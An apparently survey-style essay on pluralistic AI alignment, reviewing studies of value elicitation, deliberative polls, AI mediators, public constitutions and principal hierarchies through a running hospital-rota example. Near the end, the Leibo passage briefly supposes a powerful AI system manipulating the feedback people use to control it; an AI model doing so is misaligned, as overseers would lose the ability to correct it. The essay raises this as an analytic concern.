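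These group differences may not hold for other subjects. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared language models' judgments with those of different demographic groups in several datasets. Within a dataset, the models mostly agreed with the same groups, but those groups differed between datasets. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) points out that a characteristic such as age can predict people's ratings even when its subgroups differ from the average in opposite directions. If older women were stricter than average and older men more lenient, telling a model to answer "as an older person" would represent neither group.

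Feedback is also limited by the replies people have to choose from. Ali and colleagues cite *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than people did. The paper argues that standard methods of collecting feedback can't detect some preferences at all. A user who wants advice based on duty to her family can't show it if all four replies she is shown tell her to put herself first.

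### Everyday use of a research assistant

Ratings also miss what people do when none of the replies is acceptable. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied this with 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used chatbots for research. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when a reply didn't fit the situation, noting what they had asked, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. They then joined one of four workshops of about three hours. There they first discussed why these moments had mattered and which values were at stake, then imagined better ways to respond, using pictures as metaphors before sketching an interface.

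One participant, P7, worked with vulnerable people and asked ChatGPT for advice on handling distress during a study. The chatbot suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the research less faithful to lived experience. P7 recorded this as a misalignment. P7 tried to correct the chatbot by adding articles, naming authors and telling it to forget certain terms, but had little interest in learning prompt-writing tricks.

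In the workshop, P7's group agreed that they wanted an assistant to help them work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. P7 compared using a chatbot to herding goats, because light guidance is sometimes enough but a few rogue answers can ruin the whole job. P7 proposed an interface that would show the assumptions about knowledge behind each answer.

P7 presumably cared about the welfare of research participants before opening ChatGPT. The conversation raised the question of whether that value allowed recruiting people in crisis for the sake of authenticity. This is consistent with P7's values being fixed. But a developer would have struggled to learn P7's answer in advance, because the chatbot's argument appealed to something P7 also valued.

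Many of the other diary entries recorded plain errors, such as invented references and code that didn't work, which people with very different values would object to. In one entry, a participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. This complaint is closer to a dispute about values, since another historian might have been satisfied.

One group explicitly discussed a conflict between values. P12 asked how to trade off reliability against sustainability, presumably because each extra attempt to get a reliable answer uses more energy. P12 proposed a daily limit on use and a shared library of efficient prompts. In another group, P9 suggested sliders for balancing competing values. Several groups regarded not using the chatbot as a legitimate response, especially when using it conflicted with their ethical commitments. A developer who learns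 only from ratings would miss this response, since people who stop using a system no longer rate it.

The study doesn't show that these values arose in the situation. Arzberger and colleagues started from the view that values are situated and asked participants to name the values at risk. Participants often struggled to connect a bad reply to any value. They may have been discovering a value they already had, or working one out to complete the exercise.

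### Finding the values that matter in one setting

Naming values is easier with a suitable vocabulary. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) developed Axies, a method for listing the values for one context. They used two collections of comments from Dutch citizens, 59,461 on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 on a municipality's energy policy. Software showed each annotator comments one at a time, each time choosing the one least like those already shown. The annotator wrote down any values the comments suggested. Three annotators then merged their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

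Two groups of annotators did this for both subjects. Their energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence, and their COVID-19 lists included mental health and economic security. Two policy experts rated how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. For energy policy, they rated the energy values well above Schwartz's ten general values, and for COVID-19 policy, they rated the COVID-19 values above Schwartz's. Seventy-two online workers labelled comments with values, and they agreed with one another more often when using the Axies lists, although agreement was low with every list.

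Liscio and colleagues say that someone might put freedom above safety in general but reverse the order in a pandemic. Their experiments didn't test this, because they never compared the same person's priorities in two contexts. An Axies list may simply describe what the same general values require in a particular setting, just as fairness requires different things in loan approval and in medical diagnosis. This explanation fits the energy comments, where several Axies values overlapped with Schwartz's single value of universalism.

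They also conclude that the method gives consistent results whoever applies it. Every value on one group's list overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list for the same subject, but sharing a single comment out of 100 was enough to count as an overlap. The COVID-19 lists also differed in ways that could matter to a policymaker. One included care and control, while the other included conformity and acceptance of misbehaviour. All six annotators were highly educated, aged between 20 and 35, and living in the Netherlands.

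Knowing which values matter isn't enough to decide what a system should do. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) tried to turn values into decisions for an app that monitors people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises the patient to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional.

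In a first workshop, three of the researchers' colleagues discussed invented stories about the app. They debated, for example, whether it should ask patients if they smoke. Asking might make patients feel judged, but an app that ignored smoking could treat symptoms and miss their cause. The participants rarely named values, so the facilitator translated their remarks into value terms and checked the wording with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest and arrived at ten values, including patient autonomy, fairness and pressure on healthcare.

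The participants in a second workshop were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who had COPD. They placed coloured chips on a board to show which advice was acceptable at each level of a symptom or other factor. They added shortness of breath, which the researchers had left out, and made it one of the most important factors. When two factors pointed to different advice, they wanted the app to give the more cautious advice.

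The two groups seem to have wanted different apps. Someone in the first workshop said that a COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough, while the second group preferred caution and refused to let staff shortages limit care. The groups may have had different values, but they also answered different questions. The second group assumed that shortages were uncommon in COPD care, and one member said that cancer care would be different. The group's conclusion depended on that assumption, which a designer would have missed by recording only the conclusion.

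Workshops this small can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. If nobody in a random sample of three mentions a concern, up to 63% of the population could still share it, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 12 people, the limit is 22%. None of these workshops used a random sample, so the true share could exceed even these limits. People recruited through academic networks may differ from other users in the values being studied. PRISM has far more participants, but all of them spoke English and had signed up to do paid online tasks.

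### Whether discussion produces agreement

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and put questions to experts. They then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what people would think if they knew more about an issue and had a chance to discuss it.

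People in a dispute may reach the same conclusion, or they may agree on what the dispute is about while still wanting different things. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) studied this difference in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* by testing whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

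One of the polls analysed was about whether Australia should become a republic. The options were to keep the monarchy, have parliament choose a president, or have the public elect one. The numbers below are invented to show how the measure works for 100 people.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchy, parliament chooses, public elects | 35 | 35 |
| Parliament chooses, public elects, monarchy | 33 | 33 |
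| Public elects, monarchy, parliament chooses | 32 | 12 |
| Public elects, parliament chooses, monarchy | 0 | 20 |

Before the discussion, 67 people prefer the monarchy to a president chosen by parliament, 68 prefer a president chosen by parliament to an elected one, and 65 prefer an elected president to the monarchy. Every option loses to another, so the majority has no consistent ranking. If we order the three options with the president chosen by parliament in the middle, 68 people have single-peaked rankings, and no other order gives a higher number.

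After the discussion, 20 supporters of a directly elected president decide that a president chosen by parliament would be better than a monarch. The rankings of 88 people now fit the same line, which runs from a monarch through a president chosen by parliament to a directly elected president, and the middle option beats both alternatives. Nobody has changed their first choice and the group is no closer to a shared conclusion, but most members now seem to see the dispute as one about how far to move from the monarchy towards direct election.

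List and colleagues found that rankings tended to become closer to single-peaked after real Deliberative Polls. The increase was larger on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People didn't generally agree more on the conclusion. The result is useful to a developer who wants to pool people's judgments, because a voting rule is less likely to produce an arbitrary winner when people's rankings share this structure.

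Comparing people's views before and after a weekend of discussion can't show that the discussion caused any change. An experiment near New Haven, Connecticut, gives better evidence. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar and her colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss either airport expansion or the sharing of tax revenue first, and surveyed them between the two sessions. Discussion affected views on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than views on the airport, which had been a local controversy for years. Experiments on wording similarly suggest that people have more settled preferences about familiar matters.

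As with AI persuasion, discussion may have changed people's beliefs about the options without changing their values. The briefing materials might also have taught people to see the options in a particular order. In that case, the organisers would have supplied some of the structure that the discussion appeared to reveal.

Under some conditions, discussion brings people's conclusions closer together. For America in One Room, a 2019 event, Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 registered voters to discuss five national issues and surveyed a control group that stayed at home. They reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found differences in voting between participants and the control group about a year after the event.

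The results of a Deliberative Poll don't predict what everyone else will decide. Participants in the Australian poll moved towards having parliament choose a president, but voters rejected that proposal by 55% to 45% two weeks later. Fishkin would say that the poll measured informed opinion, which most voters never had the chance to form.

### How discussion can distort opinion

Discussion can also make people more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Afterward, the liberal groups were generally more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became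 more alike, even when members gave them anonymously.

Some people also have much more influence than others. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) studied 94 five-person groups that had to decide how to redistribute money. When women were outnumbered, they spoke much less than men if the group decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous, because the others then needed the women's consent. How much a person says in a meeting may therefore reflect the decision rule more than how strongly she feels. This is a particular problem for detecting adaptive preferences through discussion, since people who have learned to expect little may also be reluctant to speak.

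These problems seem to be less common in Deliberative Polls, which mix people with different views and use trained moderators. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin et al., 2022) examined 21 of these polls, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, and found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme, more uniform or closer to the views of their more advantaged members. Several of the researchers had helped to run such polls, so they had an interest in the result, but the sample is far larger than the one in Colorado. Even with an average near zero, one confident speaker could have persuaded everyone else in some groups.

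### AI mediators and public constitutions

A written exchange stops people from talking over one another, but someone still has to summarise what they write. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues at Google DeepMind gave that job to an AI system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

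Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these rankings to pick one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

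Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants generally preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. The preference was modest, with participants choosing the AI's version 56% of the time in the direct comparison. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to resemble the British population.

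People who all endorse a statement may still disagree about the issue it addresses. Suppose a group accepts that 16-year-olds should vote once schools teach enough about politics. One member may think the lessons already suffice, while another expects they never will. Both can endorse the statement, but they will disagree as soon as someone proposes a date. A statement can also win support because it is well written or vague.

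The mediator can influence the outcome by leaving out opinions. In an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* (2022), Bakker and his colleagues secretly based some statements on only part of a group's opinions. Members whose opinions were excluded were more likely to disagree with the result. This shows that the system responded to what people wrote, but also that whoever controls its inputs can decide whose view counts as common ground. And because participants' own positions moved during the process, part of the agreement may have come from the mediator's wording rather than their original opinions. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a false claim.

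Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let the public write rules for a chatbot in a different way. Its Constitutional AI method trains a model to judge answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. For Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written.

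Participants voted on statements but didn't discuss them, so the project can't show whether deliberation would have changed their minds. It was also designed to find consensus. Software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported and left out those that divided them, such as a proposal that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore doesn't cover some of the questions on which a chatbot has to take a side. Anthropic's researchers also removed duplicates and reworded the statements for training, which required judgments that the public didn't make.

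Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and their colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. It did about equally well in mathematics and language, and on contentious subjects it was more likely to reframe the question positively and less likely to refuse. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

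## Whose preferences AI systems should serve

About 1,000 Americans told Anthropic what they wanted from a chatbot, but the company decided which of their statements to use. Developers can learn from people's judgments without giving those people any power over the result. The question of whose preferences AI systems should serve therefore includes both whose judgments developers should learn from and who should decide how to use them.

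### Evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' own views to more cases than the designers have time to judge, and the designers may overrule them at will. In the second, evidence, raters provide information about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what their community believes. In the third, authority, designers have a reason to follow the raters' judgment because of who the raters are, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

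On the hospital ward, 60 day nurses preferred rota A, with regular weekdays, and 40 night nurses preferred rota B, with grouped nights. Suppose the hospital had instead asked which rota would lead to fewer medication errors. If each nurse judged independently and had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, so the hospital could reasonably treat the minority's answers as mistakes. But the 40 night nurses made no mistake in preferring rota B. A majority vote can still decide which rota the ward uses, but only if the nurses have the authority to decide it by vote.

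Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role according to the question.

| Question for raters | Recommended role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | There is no correct answer, and the company has a stake in its product |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | The choice to refuse needs democratic legitimacy |
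| Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's views | Community standards settle the question |
| Is its advice on a drug dose correct? | Evidence about facts | There is a correct answer |

Developers often mix these roles. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions tended to reject raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, which fits its stated aim of aligning the model with the team's own preferences. But a company that screened out raters who disagreed with it and then presented the rest as representing the public would mislead people about who was in charge. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because the company seems to share the blame for harmful answers while keeping most of the control.

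Coyne suggests that raters can have real authority if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. One could object that a company can't be bound by a panel that it recruits, pays and instructs. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. However, the law usually protects such an agency from a minister who dislikes its decisions. A panel of raters would need similar protection, perhaps from a contract or a regulator.

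### Each affected person's present preferences

Stuart Russell, who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines to learn what each person prefers. Critics have accused him of planning to install his own values in machines. In a reply printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, which draws on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell says that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He proposes that machines predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, a machine could keep a separate model for each of the world's billions of people.

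Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose rota A is one point better than B for each day nurse, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that A is one point or three points worse for each night nurse. Choosing A would then raise the ward's total by 20 points or lower it by 60, an average loss of 20, so B is the better guess. But if the assistant first asks the night nurses how much they mind, it can choose A if the answer is one point and B if it is three. Asking first therefore gains 10 points on average over always choosing B, though an assistant that was certain of its first estimate would have no reason to ask.

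Russell's verdict on the ward would therefore depend on how strongly the nurses feel, as well as on how many prefer each rota. He would treat socially formed preferences like any others. He tells Gardels that an AI system maximising everyone's total utility would reflect the supposedly communitarian values of Chinese people when its action affected only them, and the supposedly individualist values of Americans when it affected only Americans. An action that affected both would require trade-offs, whoever made the choice.

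Russell's approach doesn't protect a night nurse who stopped wanting a day post because the hospital's rules barred her from one. The assistant could predict her present preference perfectly and still leave her on nights. The approach would do better if she had always wanted a day post but assumed she couldn't have one, because Russell's machine is supposed to consider the different lives she might lead. Being uncertain about her preferences also doesn't settle whether the assistant may change them.

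A more general objection is that nobody can add up preferences without making moral choices first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel points out that a developer who learns values from behaviour has to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who behave in plainly unethical ways. Russell makes such a choice when he says that your right to life outweighs "every time" someone else's religious belief that requires killing you. A simple sum wouldn't guarantee that. If your death counted as a loss of 1,000 points and each believer gained two from it, 501 believers would be enough to justify killing you. To protect you in every case, Russell needs a rule that limits what the sum can justify, and that rule doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

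He could answer that he never set out to resolve moral dilemmas. According to the passage from his book, machines could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe for humanity. That is a good reply if the aim is to prevent human extinction, but it is less helpful to a hospital, where 40 nurses would have to live with a wrong answer even though it would not be catastrophic.

### What people would want if they were better informed

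People often want things because of false beliefs, so some researchers would have AI systems serve the preferences people would have after learning more and thinking longer. In the best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), AI would serve what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". With the last condition, Yudkowsky imagines people forming their values in a better society and gives priority to those values, so his proposal does not require values to be independent of society.

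Correcting a factual error is the easiest case. A night nurse might avoid day posts because she thinks the shift ends at six, when it ends at three. But there are many ways to inform her. Suppose 8 night nurses want day posts after the hospital tells them the hours, 15 do after a month's trial, and 22 do after six months among colleagues who love working days. The nurses are better informed in each case, and somebody has to decide which preferences count.

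Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, raise this objection against corrected or "laundered" preferences in general. Welfare economists may exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, but the theory of preferences doesn't determine which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information. Those decisions depend on a view of what is good for people. Some corrections are uncontroversial, such as telling the nurse the right hours, but the cases in which people's surroundings formed their values are usually harder.

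Better-informed people may also still disagree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the idea that rational people would eventually agree under ideal conditions the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry. Mathematicians can build a consistent geometry with or without that axiom, and researchers can likewise build a theory of AI safety with or without convergence. They prefer not to assume it, since many real disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. This evidence can't show what would happen under ideal conditions, because nobody has lived under them, but it is a good reason not to build a system that works only if people converge.

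Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition reply that a system should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and be cautious where it is unsure. So if all 100 nurses on the ward would prefer rota D, which needs six more staff, the assistant should recommend hiring them. But if the hospital can't afford that, and informed nurses remain split between A and B, their wishes don't determine which rota to use. The cautious course might be to keep the existing rota, but that favours whichever group it already suits.

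### Principles and role standards that people could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory. He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, so it fits utilitarianism more easily than a theory of rights, which holds that some acts are wrong however many people benefit. The choice of training method may therefore favour some values over others.

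Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think the people affected should negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, so a tutor, a scheduling tool and a general assistant might follow different ones. They also warn developers not to confuse people's judgments about a norm with their overall preferences. For example, a day nurse may want rota A and still think it treats the night staff unfairly. A developer who asked only which rota she wanted would miss her judgment about fairness, which is better evidence of what rule she could accept.

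On this approach, where a value comes from matters less than whether its holder can justify the demands based on it to the people they would affect. If some nurses on the day shift wanted newcomers to work nights, a system that added up preferences would count that wish, but it is hard to see why the newcomers should accept such a rule as a principle.

Nurses, managers and patients' representatives might agree that everyone should have enough rest after a night shift, that no group should always get its last choice, and that the assistant should report conflicts without trying to talk anyone out of a complaint. Given the original rankings, these standards would rule out running rota A every month. Rota B or some way of alternating the two could meet the standards, so the ward would still have to choose between them.

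The most troubling objection is that unfair conditions can affect what people accept as well as what they want. Night nurses who have learned to expect little may agree to a principle that gives them little. Requiring them to endorse it "on reflection" helps only if someone can say what counts as adequate reflection. Relying on better-informed preferences raises the same difficulty.

One reply is to seek agreement on a procedure instead of its result. LaCroix discusses a version from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), in which a system can count as aligned if people accept the process that set its goals, even if they still disagree about the goals. The night staff could then accept a rota they disliked because they had a fair say in choosing it. LaCroix grants that fair procedures can reduce conflicts over authority but doubts that they are enough. People with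 more expertise or power usually have more influence over a procedure. The system may also carry out the agreed goal badly in ways that nobody can see. For example, the nurses might all vote to protect rest, but the assistant might count all the hours between shifts as rest, including a two-hour journey home.

### Values recorded with their reasons

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what people value along with the reasons and social meaning behind it. They start from how information changes as it passes through organisations. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Similarly, a nurse's need to recover after night shifts could become a rota preference, then a vacancy rate, then a staffing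 cost from which nobody could tell what she had needed.

Writing the values down in ordinary language doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to "be helpful to users", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction fits all three responses because it doesn't define how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty.

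Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without dictating what they say. In such a model, only things that people consider part of living well might count as values, which would exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth. A norm might count only if a community follows it. A new value might count only if it improves on an earlier one, for instance by addressing something the earlier one left out.

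Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first said things like ChatGPT should tell her not to because of what the Bible says. When asked to reflect, they talked about giving her chances to consult trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a network and used it to identify the values that participants considered wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans found the process and its outcome fair, even if their own value didn't win.

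That result is encouraging, but people can find a process fair even if it misrepresents them. Someone whose deepest commitment is to obey scripture could end up with a recorded value about mentors, because the interview format suits values of that kind better than a commitment to obey. A language model conducted the interviews, and chatbots can influence people's opinions. Researchers could check for both problems by asking participants a month later, without the chatbot, whether they still recognise the recorded values as their own.

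This approach is most useful when values are socially formed. Unlike a ranking, a record of reasons can show whether someone puts her career first from ambition or because of pressure from her family. It can also distinguish moral progress from other change. When a society turns against slavery, a record of reasons could show that people came to see everyone as having equal dignity, while a list of preferences shows only that they now want something else.

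One objection is that whoever designs the grammar decides what counts as a value. A grammar might treat wealth as a mere means, for example, but a man who grew up in poverty may not see it that way. Edelman and colleagues reply that no method is neutral. A developer could ask people to choose between endless pairs of options, and needs some idea of what integrity is to pick the questions that would reveal whether someone values it. An explicit record at least lets people inspect and dispute that idea. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that preferences avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that any particular grammar is right. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

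On the ward, the developer would first ask nurses why they ranked the rotas as they did. The hospital could then protect night shifts for a nurse who looks after her father during the day, and offer a different post to a nurse who had given up hope of moving to days. However, a nurse who has adapted completely may give a sincere reason for preferring nights, and the developer would record that reason. Good reasons on both sides also won't settle the choice between A and B. A network of judgments could show which value most nurses consider wiser for this decision, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to follow it.

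### Continuing negotiation and revision

If no record, principle or calculation can settle every conflict, people need ways to challenge and change an AI system's decisions. LaCroix reaches this conclusion by comparing alignment with a problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who may not do what the principal wants. Delegating to AI can go wrong in three ways: the system may pursue a poor substitute for the real goal, people may be unable to see or check what it does, or it may serve some people at others' expense.

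| Axis | Possible failure on the ward | Who could help to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The assistant ignores travel time when it measures rest | Nurses and managers who review its measures |
| Information | Nurses can't find out why it refused a swap | An auditor with access to its records |
| Principals | Nobody asks patients about being treated by tired nurses | A committee that includes patients |

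Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the others, and the failures can reinforce one another. LaCroix gives the example of software used to decide where police patrol. Its stated goal is to reduce crime, but it is trained on arrest records, which measure police activity better than crime. More patrols produce more arrests, so heavily policed neighbourhoods keep looking dangerous. The residents, who have the strongest reason to correct the data, have the least power to do so.

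LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems take on more tasks, spread to more places and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easier to align than a general-purpose chatbot because it has a narrower target and fewer groups with conflicting demands. For complex goals, LaCroix argues that nobody can measure misalignment, because a reliable measure would also give developers a better goal to train on. This goes too far, because yearly interviews with every nurse who uses an AI assistant could reveal that it was failing them, even if the interviews were too slow and expensive to use as a training signal.

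Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* offers a technical way to keep revising a system. A language model drafts several responses, a "jury" of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Each reward model is fitted to one person's judgments. Periodically, developers ask new people to judge a small set of comparisons and add their models to the jury, without having to retrain the language model or the basic reward functions from which each juror's model is built.

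Freedman tested this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving each group different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and purity. The fitted models ranked pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed all three centuries, so the choice of rule seems to matter more when jurors are more diverse. But Freedman chose the weights herself and assumed that the same six concerns mattered in every century. The test shows that the method can recover differences its designer built in, which is much easier than following real moral change.

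She also proves a limit on how far a jury can fall behind the population. If jurors serve for ω periods, and the population's values move by at most δ in each period, outdated opinions add no more than (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error. With δ at 0.02 a month, outdated opinions add at most 0.11 if jurors serve for a year and 0.02 if they serve for three months. But the shorter term leaves only a quarter as many jurors, so chance has more influence on how well they represent the population. Errors in fitting each juror's model also add to the jury's error.

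The proof measures values only in terms of the original reward functions, so it leaves out any new concern that those functions can't express. Updating the jury prevents a system from holding people to values they no longer have but, like retraining on new ratings, it doesn't show whether the system caused their values to change.

In her tests, Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices until one has a majority. She chose it because adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the result, as it can under Borda count. On the ward, the jury would elect rota A immediately, with 60 of 100 first choices. Once the hospital opens day posts to night staff, A would win again with 75. Updating the jury would record the change in opinion but wouldn't help the remaining 25 night nurses.

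Leibo and colleagues put more weight on institutions than on voting. They argue that diverse societies hold together through laws, customs and habits of compromise, and that people can accept a court's ruling without sharing the judge's values. They therefore want AI systems to have information about the context they are used in, communities to adapt the systems to their own norms, developers to keep updating the systems, and several overlapping bodies to share control. On the ward, the nurses might set the rules for swapping shifts while the hospital set limits on fatigue and a regulator enforced them. The ward could use one rota for three months, let anyone appeal against it, and then review it. This would let the hospital act before everyone agreed, without making the first decision permanent.

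Critics may say this leaves no standard by which to condemn a bad community. Leibo and colleagues reply that their view is pragmatism rather than relativism, because people can study rigorously which institutions prevent destructive conflict. But an institution can keep the peace by teaching the people it disadvantages not to complain. The ward was peaceful when night staff had no right to apply for day posts, so judging that rule unfair requires a standard besides stability. Leibo and colleagues' proposal to spread power among several bodies would help, since one of those bodies might have challenged the rule.

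They also refuse to assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact, because standards of evidence differ between cultures. Their case for managing disagreement doesn't need this claim, since a hospital can negotiate over who works on holidays and still treat the safe dose of a drug as something its staff can get wrong. They acknowledge that a powerful AI system might manipulate the feedback people use to control it, and recommend feedback from many independent sources. That would make manipulation harder, though less so if all the sources relied on the same few AI models.

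### Who gains from calling a value distorted

Anyone who corrects or filters people's values has to decide which ones are distorted. A developer who makes that decision alone can favour the most profitable answer. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening and says each weekend that she wants to stop. A company that earns more from heavy use has a reason to treat her evening use as her real preference and her wish to stop as a passing mood. A hospital short of night staff has a similar reason to conclude that nurses are happy working nights, and that any sudden demand for day posts comes from a union campaign.

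A developer has a conflict of interest even if it accepts people's preferences as they are instead of correcting them, because it benefits from having the power to choose. As Edelman and colleagues point out, companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. A platform that counts all scrolling as a free choice profits from people who feel unable to stop.

There is a case for leaving some of these decisions to developers. Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, partly because their reputations are at stake. Leaving the decision to the developer also makes clear who is to blame when something goes wrong. These arguments are reasonable for a chatbot's tone but much weaker for software that sets work schedules, because nurses are the ones who lose sleep if the schedule is bad.

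The best safeguard is for someone with no financial stake to judge whether a preference is genuine. If the hospital pays the developer for each shift the assistant fills, neither should decide whether a nurse's wish for day work is genuine. An independent body could decide instead, applying the same test to preferences that save the hospital money and those that cost it money. The nurse should also be told what the body decides and be free to reject it. Edelman and colleagues suggest changing the incentive itself, with intermediaries that negotiate for thousands of users and pay AI companies according to how much those users benefit. But whoever measured the benefit would have much the same power as whoever judges the preferences, and would need similar checks.

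AI companies' published rules leave the companies much of the power to decide whose preferences their models serve. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to give weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though operators may not turn it against users' basic interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise place the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Under either scheme, a hospital that built a scheduling assistant would normally outrank the nurses who used it. Patients would have no authority to give the assistant instructions, although both companies tell their models to avoid harming other people.

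Both documents also restrict influence over users. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users toward the models' own agenda. Anthropic tells Claude not to manipulate or flatter people, or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. These rules address some of the effects found in experiments, but they aren't evidence of how the models behave. It's also hard to judge what people would endorse on reflection once the assistant has influenced them, so it would be better to ask them after a few weeks without it.
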